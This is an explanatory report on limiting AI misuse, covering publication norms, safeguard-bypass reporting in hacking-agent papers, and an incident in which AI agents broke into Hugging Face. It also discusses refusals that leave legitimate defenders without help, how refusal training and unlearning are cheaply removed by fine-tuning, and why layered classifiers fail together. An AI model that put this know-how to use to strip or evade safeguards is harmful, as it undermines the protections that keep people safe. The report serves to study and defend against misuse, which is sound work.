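- **Individual researchers** should disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
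- **Research leaders** should review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend researchers who identify harmful ones.
- **Conferences and journals** should include engagement with consequences in their peer review criteria and set up a separate process for reviewing papers by risk.

The extra disclosure covers what a paper contributes, why the researchers did the work, what might follow from it, and how much computing power it used. For a method of altering faces in video, the authors could name a legitimate use such as film effects, admit that people could use it to make sexual deepfakes, and point to software that detects altered images. The Partnership on AI does not expect authors to foresee every harm, but it hopes they will get better at it with practice.

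The Partnership on AI met with researchers and found that some regarded consequences as outside their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Researchers who point out a danger may only make trouble for their own paper, and praise from research leaders could help with this incentive problem. The white paper lists risks in its own advice, including a false sense of security and limits on scientific inquiry. Its bigger limitation is that all six recommendations concern how to reach a decision, and none gives a threshold for when a result is too dangerous to publish.

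### Four publication decisions

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was the first prominent staged release of an AI model. In February 2019 the company announced the text generator and published the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

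OpenAI and its academic partners used the time to study the model. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), readers surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The company had also built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, but did not consider it accurate enough to rely on alone.

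In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a plan to publish a replica of the full GPT-2 model, but he dropped it after talking with OpenAI and others. In August the two Brown University students who had rebuilt GPT-2 published their replica, which made a model of the same size available more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it had found people discussing the possibility online. This is weak evidence that the staged release worked, because GPT-2 was not very useful to propagandists and anyone who used it quietly would have been hard to detect. The release did show that a developer could measure the effect of each step before taking the next, and that how long it had to do this depended on outsiders' restraint.

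*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment that raised the question of whether to do a piece of research at all. A Swiss government laboratory for protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how the company's technology could be misused. To prepare, the company's researchers tested whether software they used to design medicines could design poisons instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored as sufficiently toxic, including known chemical warfare agents.

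Urbina and colleagues did not publish the list of molecules or make any of them. The toxicity scores were predictions, and an attacker would still have needed ingredients and a way to make the compounds. The researchers admitted that they had not thought about such misuse before, despite years of work in the field. They suggested offering such models through a controlled interface, creating a hotline for reporting concerns, and training students in the ethics of dual-use work. They also recognized that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again. A demonstration meant as a warning can therefore create some of the same danger, and it is best to weigh that risk before running one.

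In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some DNA-screening software missed. They knew who could fix the problem, which gave them a better chance of limiting the harm. Before making the weakness public, they alerted DNA suppliers and the US government and worked with the software's makers on a fix. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that the improved software caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to keep their harmful function.

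The journal *Science* published the paper without its most sensitive data and code. The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science holds that material in tiers by how dangerous it is, and checks who is asking for it and why. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the disclosure of a software flaw. However, the fix was incomplete, and it has no effect when a supplier doesn't screen its orders.

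Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, had no equivalent group of software makers to turn to. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another, and theirs used an AI model to work out how to attack each machine it reached. Because the model was open-weight, no provider could cut off the worm's access to it. A single patch could not stop the worm either, because it did not depend on a single flaw.

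Guan and colleagues therefore limited what they built as well as what they published. They added features for hiding the worm only if the demonstration needed them, and they ran their experiments on an isolated network. Before the preprint appeared in June 2026, they consulted several offices at their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. The preprint leaves out parts of the agent's design, the tools it used and some experimental details, and the researchers kept the code private. They plan to publish the test environment so that others can study defenses safely, and they are working with the university on a process to give vetted researchers access to the worm itself.

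Their account is unusually thorough and appears prominently, before the paper's introduction. But the vetting process did not yet exist when the preprint came out, so defenders were warned before they could test defenses against the real program. The redactions may also protect less than they would have a few years ago, because coding agents can now fill in some of what a paper leaves out. The researchers themselves concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. The university's involvement provided some outside judgment, though less than the separate, risk-based review that the Partnership on AI recommends.

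### How conferences came to enforce the norms

Conferences can press researchers to follow norms because academic careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work. The next year it introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact. In a later version, NeurIPS also asks authors to describe their safeguards when they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they explain why.

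Computer security conferences have gone further. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 rules of six of them. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that handles ethics inadequately, but their requirements differ a great deal. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference encourages an item or requires it only in certain circumstances.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of dual use |
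|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

None of the six conferences requires every paper to discuss dual use. Only USENIX Security always requires mitigations, though authors may instead list the risks they have left unmitigated. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only a sentence or two to ethics, so authors can have a paper rejected without knowing what would have satisfied the reviewers.

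These rules may influence work that no conference has accepted. Guan and colleagues cite the USENIX Security policy as an example of the standards they followed, although they could have posted their preprint without following any. But conferences have little power over researchers who don't need their approval, such as company staff who publish on their employer's website.

### What papers on hacking agents report

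Happe and Cito also examined how well researchers had followed these norms in a field where the danger is plain. They collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present an AI agent for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. A paper qualified if the agent was its main contribution and the researchers had run it. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the other 19, mostly preprints, by tracing later work that cited two early papers in the field.

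The audit scored each paper on eleven points. Happe and Cito drew them from the 2026 conference rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. They added one point, on whether authors considered what would happen when someone ran the same agent on a better model. For most points, a paper could address the issue explicitly, partly or not at all. One of the two researchers scored all the papers, two AI models scored them again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

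Of the 54 papers, 57% mentioned that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation. A mitigation counted as concrete if it involved reporting a newly found weakness to those responsible for it, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or advising defenders specifically on attacks by AI agents. The share rises to about a third if general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, also counts.

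Researchers took much more care to protect their own laboratories. In 91% of the papers, they described at least one precaution against accidents during the experiment, such as isolating the agent or having a person approve its actions. Those precautions do not protect anyone once an attacker has a copy of the agent and can remove them.

The figures on release show how easily an attacker could get one.

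| What the paper reports about release | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers published the source code | 21 | 39% |
| They did not publish all the code, but printed prompts used for attacks | 6 | 11% |
| They withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing | 23 | 43% |

Recognizing the danger did not make researchers withhold their code or prompts. Among papers that released either, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. Releasing an attack tool may prompt researchers to write about its risks, while those who keep their code private for ordinary reasons may see less need to. Authors who acknowledged dual use were more likely to offer defenders at least general advice (52% against 9%). They were also more likely to report a concrete measure (23% against 4%), but with so few papers that difference could be due to chance.

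The benefits claimed for these agents can also help attackers. In 72% of the papers, the stated reason for building one was that skilled testers are scarce or that the tool would make security testing available to more people. A tool that lets a small company test its network without an expert also lets an unskilled criminal attack a network. Only 15% of the papers mentioned preparing defenders, and just two noted that better models would make their agent more dangerous as well as more useful.

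Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none reported that the researchers had told the model's provider. In three other papers, the researchers did contact a provider about dangerous abilities they had observed. In the only paper that reported a new flaw in ordinary software, the researchers warned the software's maker. Happe and Cito think researchers see defeating a safeguard as a routine step and so don't think to report it. They recommend a common practice for disclosing such bypasses that gives the provider time to respond before the details become widely known.

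The audit measures what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. Some may have warned a provider without mentioning it, and some of the 23 papers that don't mention release may reflect deliberate caution. Happe and Cito tested how much this could matter by counting all 23 as deliberate withholding and all general advice as mitigation. Under these generous assumptions, researchers took some measure in 70% of papers. Happe and Cito have also worked in the field themselves. They wrote one of the two early papers and kept it in the sample.

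Happe and Cito finished collecting the papers in June 2026 and measured them against that year's conference rules, but most of the papers predate those rules. Many of the researchers had submitted or posted their work before anyone required a full ethics section. Only 37% of the papers had a separate ethics section, which USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require. This low figure is a baseline for later comparison and doesn't show that researchers are breaking the rules.

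Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will get researchers who recognize a danger to act on it. An author can satisfy most of the rules by naming the people affected and describing possible harms. Ethics boards mainly protect human subjects, so they may never review an experiment on an isolated network. Researchers whose agent uses only known attacks also have no new vulnerability to disclose. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors which concrete steps prevent harm and how much remaining harm they accept. Asking about concrete steps seems better than asking who might suffer, because a reviewer can check whether the steps exist.

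Preprints did no worse than peer-reviewed papers on nearly all the points, and their authors discussed ethics about one and a half times as often. The differences were not statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that peer review enforced these norms before 2026.

### Caution or commercial secrecy?

Withholding information can also benefit the people who withhold it, and their motive can be hard to identify, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment concerns the pace of AI development more than misuse, but as with a paper that omits its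 methods, outsiders must judge its conclusion without much of the evidence.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason fits a concern that AI is advancing dangerously fast and a company's wish to protect its lead equally well, since either would be grounds to keep useful techniques from other developers.

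Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before the assessment, says that the company cannot share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full METR report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4. White described the redacted material as "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers, but did not mention malicious users. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

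Anthropic has stated its reasons publicly, which is one requirement of the standard that Brundage and colleagues set in a 2018 report. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the report's 26 authors. The standard also requires that others be able to evaluate those reasons, which nobody can do without knowing what is missing. METR helped by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

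Anthropic does not always redact what evaluators write about it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, reports that the company could have vetoed or cut the review but removed nothing. However, that review relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written, while the November assessment drew on internal data and staff interviews, and a company has more to lose from publication when an evaluator sees more. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the assessment at all.

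Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that published evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety work, lets outside scientists help set standards, and lets the public judge whether the evaluators are any good. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company could choose friendly ones and few people would notice. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will always leave some gaps.

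Researchers have proposed ways to make such decisions less dependent on the company that benefits from them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) outlines four levels of disclosure, meant to reconcile transparency with both dangerous information and commercial confidentiality, and a procedure for settling disputes about what is too dangerous to share. In a pilot study for the proposal, none of the ten AI safety papers examined cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that outside verification is uncommon even where no company has redacted anything.

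Sharing the evidence in confidence would help to separate the two motives. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so if Anthropic's only worry is what other developers would learn, a confidential copy would remove most of that worry, though the copy could still leak. Byrne (2026), who chairs the British committee, replied to Anthropic the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne recognizes a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but argues that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". Byrne adds that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

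## Can a model be built so that it cannot or will not help with harm?

Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, and they can keep some dangerous knowledge out of it. A model trained to decline still contains the knowledge, however, and anyone who holds its weights can usually train it to answer. Leaving that knowledge out makes the model harder to misuse, but a user can often supply what is missing.

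These safeguards matter most for open-weight models. The provider of a hosted model can also run classifiers around it and close abusive accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer's only remaining safeguards are those built into the model.

### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes virology papers and security manuals as well as recipes and novels, so the model learns some of what each contains. The developer then fine-tunes the model to behave as an assistant.

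Refusal training happens in this later stage. The developer collects dangerous requests, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model to produce those refusals. The developer may also have the model write several answers to a request, score each one against a written policy, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The training also includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because otherwise the model might refuse to explain, for example, how to kill a frozen program.

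Refusal is all or nothing, so it works badly for dual-use questions. If a toxicologist and a poisoner ask the same question in the same words, a refusal leaves the toxicologist with nothing, and a full answer helps the poisoner.

OpenAI's researchers proposed a successor to refusal training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025), and the company used it to train GPT-5. The method scores the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent. It penalizes answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards other answers according to how helpful they are. The model can answer fully, answer in general terms without the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest something safer. If asked about toxic gases, it might explain which household products people should never mix and what to do after exposure, without giving quantities.

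In OpenAI's own comparisons, the method made answers to dual-use questions safer than refusal training did. The remaining failures were less severe, and the model was more helpful overall. But to give partial answers, the model must judge how much detail is too much, which is hard even for experts. The method also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and a patient user could collect acceptable fragments over many conversations and assemble them.

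### Why refusals are easy to remove

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone alters the model's weights. Refusals have very little of it, because refusal training is a form of fine-tuning and more fine-tuning can reverse it. The attacker only has to change how the model responds, not teach it chemistry or programming. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model.

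Attackers also have an advantage, because a developer would have to make refusals hold against every kind of later training, while an attacker needs only one kind that works and can try as often as they like in private. Researchers have tried to design safeguards that resist such training, but O'Brien and colleagues report that existing techniques consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

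Removing the safeguards is cheap even when the model is very capable. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, built a complete attack on a component of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) takes these figures from an analysis by Anthropic and puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, but the cost is consistent with the earlier research. An opportunist might not spend that much, but an organized gang would, and once someone shares an altered copy, others can get it for free.

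Some open-weight models have few effective safeguards for an attacker to remove. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI and the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated network.

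### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer assembles one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain, then trains the model to do badly on the first set without getting worse on the second. Unlearning costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Circuit breaking, a closely related method, works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on a harmful text x, and h(x) the altered model's activations on the same text. In simplified form, training reduces the quantity

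L = a · max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + b · ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖,

where y is a harmless text and the constants a and b set the balance between the two aims. The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Reducing it scrambles the processing of harmful text. The distance term penalizes any change in the processing of harmless text.

A model that has been made to unlearn a forbidden subject can fail a test on it and still hold most of the information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retaught them some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be deduced from the retaught ones. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy, which should not have happened if the information had been removed.

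The suppressed knowledge can even return by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by circuit breaking on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could therefore disable the safeguard without knowing it existed. O'Brien and colleagues add that unlearning is prone to serious side effects and hard to evaluate.

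### Filtering the training data

Data filtering keeps the model from ever learning the harmful material, so developers don't have to remove it later. Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a developer that changes its mind must train again.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons as their test subject, and filtered in four steps:

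1. They used a language model to draw up a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the main collection, passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. It had learned the distinction from 198,184 labeled examples, which included harmless biology.
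3. The researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold and made up the difference with others, so that the total amount of training stayed the same.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left.

The keyword search saves computation because it passes only a small share of the text to the classifier, which needs far more computing power. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train a model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

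The researchers trained models with two strengths of filter. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords flagged. The milder version used the classifier only in the last phase of training, which covered 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model processed. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. This left 868 questions. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about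 as well as chance on that test.

The filtered models did no worse on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. This was the study's most encouraging result for developers, who might otherwise have had to choose between safety and general ability.

### Does ignorance survive tampering?

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Teaching a model a subject it has not learned takes much more data and computing than training it to stop refusing.

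The table compares filtering with circuit breaking under four kinds of attack.

| What the researchers did to the model | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on threat-related biology | Held for 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| Fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text | Held | Soon failed |
| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
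| Fine-tuned it and also supplied the passage | Failed | Failed |

Models with both safeguards did best overall, since each safeguard blocked an attack that defeated the other. But even these models failed against an attack that combined fine-tuning with a passage containing the answer, and a real attacker could do the same.

The test ended at 10,000 steps, so it does not guarantee resistance to longer attacks. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. A criminal group could afford many times that, and a state could afford even more. The models tested were also small. Kimi K3, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, is roughly 400 times as large, and a larger model may be better at working out a missing fact from related ones. The study shows that filtering makes tampering much more expensive than refusal training does, but not how expensive tampering would be for the models that worry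 governments most. WMDP-Bio also measures factual knowledge, and making a weapon would require much more than that.

Replacing the missing facts with false ones did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. The researchers had a model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors in them and added the results to the training data. These false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

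### When someone supplies what is missing

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

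How much this helps an attacker depends on what the model adds to the source. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably offers little extra help. This argument is persuasive for a single fact on a single page, but weaker for a task that involves reading fifty papers, noticing where they disagree and writing a plan. AI agents have become better at that kind of work since 2025.

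Filtering training data and withholding details from papers therefore support each other. Filtering protects best when the missing details are hard to find elsewhere, and withholding them achieves little if a model has already learned them from another source.

Filtering also requires a developer to decide in advance which knowledge is dangerous, and any dangerous subject the developer overlooks stays in the training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

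### Filtering in biological design models

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences instead of prose and can propose new sequences. Their training data looks simpler to filter than prose because public databases label each sequence with the organism it came from. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when it trained Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model released in 2025. It kept viruses that infect bacteria.

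The same labels make it easy to find the missing data and put it back. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained a slight ability to recognize variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although the added data included no sequences from that virus. It scored 0.6 on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

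A score of 0.6 is too weak to be much use in practice, and predicting a sequence is a long way from designing a working virus. Still, 110 viruses is very little data compared with the 305 million tokens that the filtered language models withstood. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the strong result for language models may not carry over to models of DNA.

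### Filtering hacking skill out of a coding model

The largest public trial of filtering so far came in October 2026, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the tasks the model learned from by trial and error, but kept general programming material. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open models to exceed the hacking ability of the most advanced existing models.

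Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which few developers have done in public. It gave the models recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint, and asked them to take control of the program. A model had three attempts at each task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open models.

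| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the new ability in place. Without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 points over its predecessor, and filtering reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points.

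Filtering probably achieved less here than in *Deep Ignorance* because hacking depends less on separate facts. Exploiting a flaw mostly takes the ability to read a large program, reason about how it handles memory and test a guess, and a developer cannot remove those skills from a model it sells for programming. Timing may matter too. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, but the new model is Kimi K3 with much more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so its filtering came after the original pretraining.

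### Worst-case testing before a release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to consider how others could modify the model to cause harm. In a worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes its own model to be as dangerous as possible, measures how dangerous it becomes, and compares it with models that people can already get.

OpenAI carried out the first large test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The company had filtered some dangerous material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. For the test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025), it assumed that an attacker would get past those safeguards. It trained one version of the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web,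 since an attacker might look up whatever the filter had removed. It trained another version on hacking exercises in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High" in both biology and hacking. Gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

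Such a test is more informative than checking whether the model refuses, because its result doesn't depend on safeguards that an attacker can remove, and it estimates marginal risk directly. OpenAI also knows more about training its models than almost any attacker, so its result is probably close to the worst anyone could have achieved at the time.

The last qualification matters because people keep finding better ways to train a model after its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 as Moonshot hosted it, without fine-tuning it for harm, and published their results four days before the weights were due. On 41 flaws in a browser component, K3 never took full control of the target, while the most capable models did so 20 times on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3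 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Three months later, Moonshot's further training had more than doubled K3's score on the company's own test, even with the security data removed. Few attackers have Moonshot's computing budget, but K3 could evidently be made much more capable than a test of the unaltered model could show. A government that wants to know what a release will make possible should therefore ask for test results from both before and after fine-tuning.

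Comparison with substitutes has a different weakness. Each new open-weight model becomes a substitute against which the next is compared, so many small additions can add up to a large one, as with papers. K3 scored 32% on the browser test, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for hacking, scored 24%.

### What recent open releases document

OpenAI's account of gpt-oss covers filtering, refusals and fine-tuning for harm. Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro is narrower but unusually candid. It includes a principle for release and the score with and without the cuts. Moonshot also justifies the release by pointing to substitutes. Maier reports that, according to Moonshot, the model still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months.

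The comparison with and without the cuts measures what the model lost when Moonshot removed security data. It does not test the worst case, in which an attacker puts such data back. A buyer or regulator most needs to know how many of the missing points would then return, and at what cost. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that the answer depends on how thoroughly the model missed the material the first time, and K3.1 Pro had already acquired most of the skill.

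Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, 2026. Amazon's launch announcement (2026) compares Ergo with rivals on programming, office work, speed and price. K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on three of the four public programming tests, so Ergo may add little to what a hacker could already download. However, tests of ordinary programming are only a rough guide to how useful a model would be to a hacker.

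Amazon says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission that it tests its Nova models for dangerous capabilities against "Critical Capability Thresholds" and adds safeguards before it deploys any that reach them. This description does not cover Ergo. For an open-weight model, the same test would also have to cover what other people could train it to do, and any safeguard would have to withstand that training.

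### What legitimate users lose

Filtering biology training data mostly disadvantages biologists. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did as well as unfiltered ones in high school and college biology, but the paper excluded virology and medical genomics from that comparison because those subjects overlap with the removed material. A virologist developing a vaccine would presumably find a filtered model less useful, but the study does not measure how much less.

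Crude filters remove more data than necessary. In the last phase of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Using the classifier to review the flagged documents reduced that share to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of them as acceptable. A developer that can run the classifier has little reason to discard those documents.

An honest biologist can make up for some of the knowledge filtered out of a model by putting the relevant papers in the prompt, but an attacker would do the same. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a library of sensitive material only for users it trusts. That would not work for open weights, because anyone can connect any library to a model on their own machine.

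Security researchers lose more directly, because their job is to find and exploit flaws. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect older software that gets little attention, yet its cuts reduced the skill those inspections need. Unlike biologists, defenders cannot restore that skill by adding a few papers to the prompt, because the model lacks practice.

Refusals can also leave defenders without help during an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. To analyze data from the incident, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that restrictions on security work will push customers of American companies toward Chinese rivals. Those restrictions do little to slow an attacker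 who already has an open-weight model with its refusals removed, so in such cases they mainly hinder the people trying to respond.

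## What can the provider of a hosted model detect and block?

Every request to a hosted model and every answer passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can check both, cut an answer off partway, and later review everything an account has done. Classifiers now stop most known ways around a model's refusals and have become cheap to run. But dangerous requests are so rare that nearly everyone who sets off an alarm is innocent, which limits how a provider can fairly respond to an alarm.

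### One request from start to finish

If someone asks a hosted model how to produce a toxin in larger quantities, an input classifier can score how dangerous the request is. If the score is above a threshold, the provider can block the request, send it to a weaker model, or run more checks before showing the user anything. A request that scores lower reaches the main model, which may still refuse because of its training. If the model begins to answer, an output classifier scores the text as the model generates it and can stop it mid-sentence.

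The provider also reviews accounts over weeks or months. Forty questions that follow the steps of a production process are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single question about growing bacteria. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 era, says that when a filter keeps blocking the same user, the provider may send a warning, temporarily reduce the user's access, or close the account. In the most serious cases, it can also contact the police.

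OpenAI sets out a procedure for handling risky requests from companies that build products on its models. It sorts requests by risk, and a customer that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error message and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access. One customer may be an app with thousands of users, so OpenAI recommends attaching a fixed identifier to each user's requests, such as a scrambled version of an email address. It can then act against one person without cutting off everyone else. It may first hold back an answer while it runs further checks. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely, and it currently cannot unblock one.

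A ban applies to an account, and the person behind it may have others. A blocked person can also open a new account unless the app prevents it. Extortionists, for example, used a company's stolen API key for three weeks.

### Layers that fail together

Engineers call this arrangement defense in depth. If one safeguard misses a dangerous request, another may catch it. Extra layers help less when they tend to miss the same requests. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third layers block nothing that the first doesn't.

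Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. For two layers,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Two layers of safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 1% if their misses were independent. If the second layer misses 80% of the attacks that the first one missed, perhaps because both were trained on the same examples, 8% get through. A determined attacker makes this worse by looking for requests that every layer misses.

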